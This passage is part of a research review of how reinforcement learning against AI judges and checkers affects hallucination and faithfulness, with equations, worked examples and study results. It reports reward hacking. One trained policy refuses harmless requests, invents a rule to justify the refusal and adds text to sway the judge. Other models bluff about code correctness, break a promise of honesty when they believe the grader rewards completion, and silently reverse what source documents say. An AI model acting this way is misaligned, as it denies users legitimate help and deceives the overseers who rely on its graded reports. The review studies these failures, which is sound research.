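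Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it earned a reward only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. But following hints was a useful shortcut, because a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that policies learn shortcuts than that worthless details spread.

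### When an unchecked claim competes with a checked one

In the break-even model, the policy either adds a detail or leaves it out. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a different choice, between a claim that no one checks and a claim that has to pass a test. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward of $b$ for answering "correct" whether or not that is true. It receives $r$ for answering "buggy" if the function fails on the input it gave.

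On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, so it is the better choice on average when $pr/b > 1$. This comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training rightly reinforces the answer "correct" on those, and some of the effect carries over to buggy functions. To a first approximation, the model becomes more honest about buggy functions when

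$$\tilde{p} \times \frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The symbol $\tilde{p}$ is the model's success rate at finding inputs that fail, with most weight on functions for which it still gives both answers, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. The term $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct functions:

$$\kappa = \frac{s \times c \times W_o}{b \times W_t}$$

Here $W_o$ and $W_t$ measure how undecided the model still is on correct and buggy functions, $c$ is how much less "buggy" pays than "correct" on a correct function, and $s$ measures how strongly training on one kind of function affects the answers on the other. (This $c$ and $s$ are unrelated to those in the earlier equations.)

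For example, let $r = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\tilde{p} = 0.7$, so the left side is 1.4. If $\kappa$ starts at 1, the right side is 2, so honesty falls at first. As the model settles on the right answer for correct functions, $\kappa$ shrinks, and honesty starts to rise once $\kappa$ drops below 0.4.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, where bluffing meant claiming without proof that a statement follows from the given rules. Others used code and school maths. No training run ended with honesty collapsed when $pr/b$ was above 1, with $p$ measured before training.

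To test whether the check itself mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. The lottery used the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward was the same at the start. On one set of puzzles with $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell sharply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four runs with the lottery, it collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at them, and its success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, enough to make honesty the better choice. The lottery also rewarded bad attempts, so the model did not learn to make better ones. Tests of the collapsed models' internal activations could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, so the models had learned to bluff without losing that information.

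The predicted early dip also appeared. In puzzle runs slightly above the threshold, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering. In code runs with $pr/b = 1.25$, it fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. When the researchers left the correct functions out of one code run, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model was calling every correct function buggy.

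Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused the same problem in a milder form, because the push towards answering "buggy" spread to correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen when $pr/b$ was above about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models labelled 79% and 78% of correct functions as correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, the figures were only 45% and 52%.

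Some of this should apply to judges of prose. An unsupported claim that the judge seldom catches is like the bluff, and a claim whose citation the judge checks is like the honest attempt. A judge that gives credit for citations without opening them would resemble the lottery, because it would reward bad citations as readily as good ones. Punishing additions too heavily could also make a policy leave out things the source says.

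The exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to summaries. These tasks had an exact checker and two possible verdicts, while a summary contains many claims and often gets a single score from a judge that makes mistakes in both directions. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and no one has tested the formula on open-ended writing.

### Varied training and pleasing the grader

Adding construction dates helps a policy only on tasks where the judge rewards them. A more general strategy, called reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, which could help on every task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work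 across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a toy model, supports the same hypothesis.

If this is right, training with many different judges would make any one judge's quirks less useful to exploit but could make the policy better at exploiting judges in general. The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one behavior and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader was said to reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies looked at reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so they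 are weak evidence about training against judges of prose.

### When the argument fails

In the break-even model with 40% detection, a penalty above about 1.07 removes the incentive to invent details. But a judge also flags some details that the source supports. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, a penalty above 3 also removes the incentive to include supported details. With GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 27% under the new FACTS prompt, that limit drops to about 1.1. A less accurate judge therefore leaves a narrower range of penalties that discourage invention without discouraging supported details.

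A high detection rate also works, provided it holds for the claims the policy learns to write. An average detection rate of 80% is not enough if the judge nearly always misses one kind of claim that the policy can easily produce.

A KL penalty limits small incentives much better than large ones. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting model's odds of adding a detail by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the detail's average gain. Suppose the starting model adds a date to 5% of summaries and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. A gain of 0.02 raises this share to only 8%. If the judge never flags dates, the gain is the full 0.3 and the share rises to 99%.

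Finally, GRPO can't reinforce a detail that the policy never writes. If a particular invention appears once in 10,000 answers, only about one in 160 groups of 64 will contain it, so it may never become common. Many unsupported claims are far more common. If they appear in 10% of answers, an average group of 64 has about six examples to reinforce. The same limit makes an established habit hard to remove. When every summary in a group contains an invented date, a better judge lowers all their scores equally, and the advantages don't change.

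## What happened when models were trained against judges

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closest to testing whether training against a preference judge leads a model to make things up. Chen, Asai and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty to train two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real chatbot requests that call for factual answers. In one version of the experiment, the only reward was a language model's rating of each answer's overall quality, from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the models were wrong before and after training on that rating.

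| Test | Unit | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Claims in long answers | 76.2% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| WildHallucination | Claims in long answers | 47.6% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| PopQA | Short answers | 71.2% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice answers | 50.0% | 48.0% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

On average, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the smaller one. Error rates on short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4% and from 68.7% to 67.2%, respectively. The models answered from memory, so these rates measure factuality rather than faithfulness to a document.

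Short answers have no room for the extra detail that judges tend to reward, so this pattern fits the break-even model, in which invented details become more common when the reward they can bring outweighs the risk of a penalty. Other explanations are possible. Qwen3-8B may have become better at GPQA's science questions, since its accuracy when it had to answer every question rose from 48.2% to 52.2%.

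### How much the small rise shows

The results tables have no error bars, and the changes are small. All four long-answer results went up, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were independent and equally likely to go either way. They are not independent, because they come from only two models. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the most factual of their own answers. This light training lowered the long-answer averages by 1.0 and 2.4 points, so increases of 3.5 and 1.9 points are not much larger than the changes that light training of any kind might produce.

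The rise could also come from either more wrong claims or fewer correct ones, and only more wrong claims would mean that training against the judge had made the model fabricate more. Before training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained about 30 claims each, of which about nine were correct. Adding five wrong claims to each biography would raise the error rate by about four points, and so would losing one or two of the correct ones.

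Reinforcement learning itself is unlikely to be the cause. A reward that checked answers against web pages cut Qwen3-8B's rate on long answers to 37.5% with the same prompts and algorithm.

The judge-trained models made more errors without improving much elsewhere. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model grades the answers, Qwen3-8B rose from 54.7 to 55.0, and on the similar Arena-Hard it fell from 18.7 to 18.0. Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions fell from 87.2 to 82.2, and the smaller model's fell from 86.1 to 74.3. Chen and colleagues stopped a run once any such benchmark dropped by more than 10%, so longer training might have had larger effects.

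One of the researchers' examples suggests how a judge can penalize an error but do little to discourage it. The judge scored an answer with a factual mistake lower than a fully correct answer, but when the researchers corrected the mistake, that answer's score rose by only 0.1. That is very little on a ten-point scale, although it would be equal to a full point out of ten if they had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

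In the group of four footbridge summaries, the standard deviation was 1.41, so a gain of 0.1 from correcting the error would raise a summary's advantage by about 0.07. Summary A's two-point lead over the plain summaries made its advantage 1.41 higher than theirs. With rewards like these, training would push about 20 times as hard towards summary A's style as towards correcting the error. But this is a single example, and the judge may well penalise other errors more heavily.

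The experiment also covers only one judging set-up and two models from the same family, each with at most 8 billion parameters. A judge that could search the web or compare the answer with a source document might have caught enough errors to reverse the result.

### Similar judges, very different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies for much longer, up to 1,200 steps, and usually without a KL penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), they used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models, on its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these small judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The small judges then supplied the rewards for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies during training.

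Policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell, which is the usual pattern of reward over-optimisation. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The judges' results on a fixed test did little to predict this. The table shows how well five of them agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

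| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

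The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the policies trained against it. Gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement.

Training on AI preference labels that agree better with people's can still help. Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies that differed only in how well the AI's labels matched people's, and raters preferred the policy trained on the better-matched labels significantly more often. The comparison involved only two policies and does not show what longer training would have done.

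### High scores for answers that deceive the judge

The policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly had not become good assistants. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, made up a rule that supposedly required the refusal, and added text meant to convince the judge that the response was appropriate. The policies' scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, probably because the policies had discovered such strategies.

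The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and presumably picked up its weaknesses too, which would explain why the trick worked on both. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That score ranked the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

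The policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts. A second Llama policy, which learned from a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a related form of deception. It scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost the same as o3. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not score this high, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Liu and colleagues tried rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions, including adding rules against this trick, but the judge still rewarded it. A developer who checked the training judge against a stronger one would have seen both judges' scores rise, but reading a sample of outputs revealed the problem immediately.

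Although the study did not measure hallucination, the invented rule is an example of it, because the policy states the rule as fact and nothing in the user's request supports it. Judges rewarded the rule because it made a refusal look justified. This failure is much stranger than a wrong construction date, and not every long training run is likely to end this way. But it shows that a policy can learn to make unsupported claims about the task itself, which a judge may be less likely to check than claims about the outside world.

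### Whether the policy is aiming at the grader

A policy can learn such a trick by trial and error, without any notion of a judge. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can also make a model act on its beliefs about the grader. To test honesty, the researchers took versions of o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other's claimed the reverse.

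In the test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap due to what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

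The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents. Documents about a grader that rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour. But persuading it that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, so its dishonesty could be changed, at least in this test.

If a model trained on prose behaved the same way, it might invent details when it believed a judge would reward them, but not when it expected them to be checked. Its hallucination rate in an evaluation would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But this is an extrapolation from coding tasks with planted beliefs.

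### Training on human preferences

Human raters can be fooled too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices. After a language model was trained this way, people thought its answers were considerably better, but their correctness stayed about the same or even declined. Much the same happened with the judges in Liu and colleagues' study.

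Whether preferences come from people or an AI may therefore matter less than what the judge can check. In one of the first studies of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Lee and colleagues trained one policy to summarize Reddit posts using people's preferences and another using those of Google's PaLM 2. Raters liked the two equally. They chose the human-feedback policy over the starting model 73% of the time and the AI-feedback policy 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

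When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human preferences sometimes invented plausible details where the policy trained on AI preferences did not. One invented detail was the writer's age, given as 20 although the post neither stated nor implied it. The policy trained on AI preferences had more problems with style, including run-on sentences in some summaries.

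They had the impression that the AI's preferences had produced more faithful but less polished summaries. If so, that would count against the idea that AI judges are especially prone to rewarding fluent but invented content. But the evidence for it is weak. In a blind test on 70 examples, raters ranked the summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the policies.

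The comparison also doesn't show whether either policy invented more details than the model it started from. Both wrote longer summaries than that model, so they had more opportunity to add unsupported details. Raters still preferred both to the starting model after a correction for length, but an overall preference doesn't measure faithfulness.

### Summaries that reverse what a source says

Training on preferences can also make a model unfaithful in a way that has little to do with filling gaps. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues asked models to summarise 940 pairs of invented documents. Each pair contained two nearly identical reports of a large study, one with a conclusion that models tend to agree with and the other with the opposite conclusion. A faithful model should summarise both equally accurately.

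The researchers measured the gap, in percentage points, between the two rates of faithful summaries. They could track it through training for four open models whose developers had released intermediate versions. The developers trained each model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then with DPO on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

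| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO | Gap in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO made these models less faithful mainly when they summarised disagreeable documents. Tulu 3 70B summarised 92.9% of those documents faithfully before DPO and 65.5% afterwards. On the agreeable documents, the figure fell only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.7%.

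This failure differs from adding a date to the footbridge article because the models changed something the source did say. Suppose a document reports that a large study found a vaccine dangerous, when the vaccine is in fact safe. A summary that says the study found it safe is right about the vaccine but unfaithful to the document, and it misleads the reader about what the study found. A reward for factuality could encourage this error, while a strict check against the document would catch it.

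The gap also depended on the model having a firm belief about the question. On political, historical and open scientific questions, where models have no firm belief, Tulu 3 70B had almost no gap even after DPO. A model that invents the age of a footbridge usually has no firm belief about it either, so these results are weak evidence that DPO encourages that kind of invention.

Some of the failures were refusals, which don't give the reader a false idea of what the document says. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 models and versions tested, at 32.3 points. On disagreeable documents about safety and social bias, it refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the conclusion only 1.3% of the time.

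### Did the preference data cause the reversals?

Zahraei and colleagues suspected that safety training was responsible, because preference data may teach a model that repeating a harmful claim is worse than misreporting a document. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tulu 3's data with and without the safety-related examples. Removing those examples reduced the post-DPO gap on safety-related documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points. But the gap on factual and mathematical documents rose from 20.8 to 25.0, and the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, so the safety examples explain only part of the problem.

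Changing which summary wins had a larger effect. The researchers reran the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which a faithful summary of a disagreeable document beat an unfaithful one. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which shows that the preference pairs can influence this behaviour considerably. They did not test whether the retrained model lost other abilities or became less safe.

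Zahraei and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward model gives unfaithful answers higher scores. They used Tulu 3's reward model and 1,880 pairs of answers, written from fixed templates to keep length and style similar within each pair. The model preferred the faithful answer in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones. The one clear exception was documents that contradicted well-known facts, where it preferred the faithful answer in only 23.1% of pairs.

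They then repeated the test with answers that models had actually written. On safety-related documents, the unfaithful answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also scored outputs from successive points in DPO training. Unfaithful answers again scored higher on the safety-related documents, and the difference was significant at every point for OLMo 3 7B but at only four of ten for Tulu 3 8B.

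The unfaithful answers in the second test were often fluent, well-organised corrections, so the reward model may have been rewarding their quality. Zahraei and colleagues do not claim it prefers unfaithful answers. The results fit a weak preference for faithful answers that good writing can easily outweigh, the same problem preference judges had with summaries A and B.

DPO learns directly from preference pairs, so the reward model did not provide the training signal that produced the gap. Determining how much of the gap comes from DPO and how much from the preferences would require models trained by different methods on the same data.

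### More unsupported claims, or more confident ones?

Training can increase the number of confident hallucinations without adding errors. Suppose an answer has ten unsupported claims, five of them hedged. If training removes the hedges, the number of confident hallucinations doubles but the hallucination rate stays the same. Chen and colleagues' figures for long answers can't show this change, because a wrong claim counts as wrong however the model phrases it.

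*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF leads models to overstate how sure they are of their own answers. The researchers traced this to the reward models used with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which tended to favour answers with high confidence scores regardless of quality. When they adjusted the rewards to counter this, the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and performance stayed about the same.

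That is good evidence that preference training can affect stated confidence, but a model could give itself a higher confidence score without wording its claims more confidently. The preference judges that Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested favored plain statements most, so training against those judges would probably remove hedges without adding phrases like "very confidently".

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines a broader problem, which it defines, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as making statements without regard for their truth. The researchers used an index of indifference to truth and three datasets, including a new one with 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. They found that RLHF made the problem significantly worse. Their four categories are unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and misleading uses of true statements, so an overall increase doesn't show that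 models made more unsupported claims. It also doesn't show that they sounded more certain, because weasel words are often hedges.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident answers, so a plausible fabrication earns more reward than an admission of ignorance, and the model learns to fabricate. The work on confidence scores supports the claim about annotators' preferences. The short questions in Chen and colleagues' experiment are a counterexample to the claim that the model learns to fabricate, since both models could answer "I don't know" and both gave slightly fewer wrong answers after training on the judge's ratings.

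When summarizing all 940 disagreeable documents, Tulu 3 70B silently reversed the conclusion in 2.8% of its summaries before DPO and 23.9% afterwards. The share that it merely hedged, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 3.5% to 3.6%.

Confident errors seem to have become more common after DPO mainly because there were more errors. More summaries stated the opposite of the source with no sign of doubt, while the number of hedges, which were already rare before DPO, did not fall. Zahraei and colleagues instead interpret the result as DPO training away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible.

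The style of the source made a large difference. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, only two of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without saying so, and the most common failure was hedging. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented documents, which sounded like official research reports. DPO might therefore affect tone less with everyday sources, but this test did not compare models before and after DPO.

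Hallucination can also increase with no preference judge involved. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, with models trained without it, such as DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that hallucination increases because only a correct final answer is rewarded, which leaves the earlier steps unchecked. The cause is uncertain, because some of the models compared, the smaller "distilled" versions of R1, learned by imitating R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), the same kind of reward affected content more than tone, lowering the score for factual support by 0.43 and the score for avoiding overclaiming by 0.10.

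## Rewards that check claims against outside evidence

When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the judge's overall rating with rewards that checked answers against web pages, the same models made fewer errors instead of more. Such rewards measure something close to factuality. Most use claim verification, in which a pipeline extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web or an encyclopedia for evidence on each one, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts into one score.

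In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compare the three best-known pipelines. FActScore's method of extracting facts suits only biographies. SAFE works on other subjects, rewrites claims that contain vague references such as "he", and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers thought this relevance check discarded too many good claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and gives credit for any that the evidence supports, even if they don't answer the question.

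Checking claims is slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore needed 33 searches, 336,000 tokens of model input and nearly four minutes per answer. Running the steps in parallel cut the time to 11 seconds, which is still slow for GRPO because it has to score every answer in every group. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes less than five seconds by using 32 graphics processors for checking alone.

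### Rewarding detail and relevance

If the reward is simply the share of claims with support, one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore added two terms, in a method that other researchers call FactGRPO:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times [\text{better than reference}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

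The first term is the share of supported claims, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also works slightly against short answers, since one correct claim out of one scores 0.5 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The logarithm gives more credit for detail, though each extra fact adds less than the one before. The last term is meant to stop the policy from listing true facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

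Suppose someone asks about the Mill Lane footbridge. Answer C makes ten claims about the bridge, eight of which have support, and the judge prefers it to the reference. Answer D admits to knowing little about the bridge and makes 30 claims about footbridges in general. The evidence supports 29 of them, but the judge prefers the reference. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the rewards are:

| | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Total |
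|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 8/11 = 0.727 | 0.022 | 0.1 | 0.849 |
| Answer D | 29/31 = 0.935 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.969 |

Answer D gets the highest reward although it is nearly useless, and C would get it only if $\mu$ were above 0.22. Models do write answers like D. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a version of this reward without the relevance term, the model wrote that it had no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. The precision term for that answer was 0.93, so a relevance term of at most 0.1 would have made little difference.

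The relevance term did have a clear effect in the original experiments, which started from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
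| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version trained with rewards for precision and relevance as their main model. Its hallucination rate was 31.9%, compared with 55.0% for the starting model. It also gave 23% more supported claims, the paper's headline gain in detail, although its reward did not include the detail term. The precision reward alone also increased the number of supported claims, so the collapse into short answers did not happen in these runs.

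The version rewarded for precision and detail had the highest share of supported claims but, with GPT-4o as the judge, the lowest win rate of the five trained models. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at factual precision and the number of correct facts would have chosen this version.

Of the 23.1-point improvement in the share of supported claims, 10.9 points came from supervised fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers, before reinforcement learning. After the same fine-tuning, DPO on pairs that differed in precision reached a share of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The DPO pairs didn't account for relevance, and the online run that left out relevance also had a win rate below 50%, so this comparison doesn't show that online training is better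 than DPO.

The evaluation used the original VeriScore, with different models from those that supplied the reward. This reduces the risk that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one checker, but the evaluation and the reward share a basic method, and no people checked the answers.

### Failing the whole answer for one contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues designed a simpler reward that doesn't extract claims. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer. The reward was 0 if it found a contradiction and 1 otherwise. This method was two to four times as fast as VeriScore. The table compares the two rewards.

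| Model and reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

With the binary reward, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong claims.

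This is surprising, because the test is lenient. The checker's instructions are to pass information missing from the passages as long as it doesn't contradict them. If none of the passages gives the footbridge's construction date, "built in 1887" passes.

The all-or-nothing rule probably compensates for many of these misses. Suppose the checker catches each wrong claim only 20% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with 21 wrong claims then passes about 1% of the time ($0.8^{21}$), and an answer with five passes 33% of the time. Removing any one wrong claim makes the answer 25% more likely to pass, so training strongly favors removing it even though the checker would usually miss it.

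In practice, a checker's failures to catch false claims are correlated. Obscure subjects have fewer web pages, so a policy could learn that made-up claims about them are unlikely to be caught. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

The binary reward also gives no credit for correct details. In the break-even model, $d$ would be zero, so adding a claim could never raise the expected reward. A one-line answer with no risky claims gets the same reward as a full and accurate one.

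The KL penalty keeps the answers informative. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty keeps the starting model's relative odds between any two answers that pass. If the starting model favoured the fuller of two correct answers, the trained model should too. In one comparison, however, a policy trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell, while 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without that problem, so the right value probably depends on the model.

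### When the trained model says "I don't know"

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns the full reward of 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues allowed the models to abstain on two sets of short questions: PopQA, which asks about people, places and other things of varying fame, and GPQA. The published rates imply these results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
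| PopQA, binary reward | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, binary reward | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only about two right ones. The tradeoff was worse on GPQA, where it gave 22 fewer wrong answers but lost nearly five right ones. The model had not forgotten anything, because its accuracy when it had to answer every question rose slightly, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

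The reward doesn't encourage the policy to answer questions it could get right, since abstaining is always safe. The KL penalty presumably prevented the policy from abstaining on everything by keeping it close to the starting model, which rarely abstained.

VeriScore training reduced wrong short answers much less, especially for the smaller model. An abstention contains no supported claims, so VeriScore would probably give it little or no reward.

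### Lost quality or the judge's taste?

VeriScore training lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. GPT-4.1 judged the responses by overall preference, so it might have penalized the model for leaving out invented details that looked informative. If it did, the lower score would partly reflect an improvement.

The binary reward results are evidence against this as the main explanation. Training with that reward removed even more wrong claims and also shortened the answers, yet the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. Without AlpacaEval's length correction, the win rate was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after. The judge evidently didn't penalise a model just for being brief or for leaving out errors.

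Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore-trained model wrote vaguer answers, with high-level statements that were trivially true. Human readers would probably mark these answers down for that too. Tests that don't rely on a judge's taste showed little damage. The score for following checkable instructions rose from 87.2 to 88.7, and most scores for knowledge, reasoning and code fell by less than two points. But those tests don't measure whether a long answer is informative.

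Most of the drop was therefore probably a real loss of useful content, but the two causes can't be separated without human ratings. The loss may also come from this particular reward rather than from claim verification in general. The description of the VeriScore reward mentions no relevance term, and in the FactGRPO experiments the win rate was 43.5% without such a term and 54.4% with one.

The researchers also tested rewards between the two designs. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold still reduced answer quality. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy added correct but less relevant statements. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker also failed, because the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. The binary reward's advantage seems to depend on both judging the answer as a whole and giving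 no partial credit.

### Rewarding particular facts

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, points out that a policy can lower its hallucination rate by padding its answers. If two of an answer's ten claims are wrong, the rate is 20%. Adding ten true but trivial statements halves the rate without correcting either error. *Baichuan-M3* counters this by weighting claims by how informative they are.

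Li, Wang and colleagues instead reward a policy for covering a list of specific facts, an approach they call dual-fact alignment. The starting model writes eight answers to each question, and a pipeline extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. After duplicates and unimportant items are removed, the supported claims form a checklist. Training rewards the policy for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A small model trained on the supported and refuted claims also scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

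General facts about footbridges would earn credit for coverage only if they were on the checklist for that question. The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-14B. The win rate compares each trained model with the pretrained model it started from, which is not a strong baseline.

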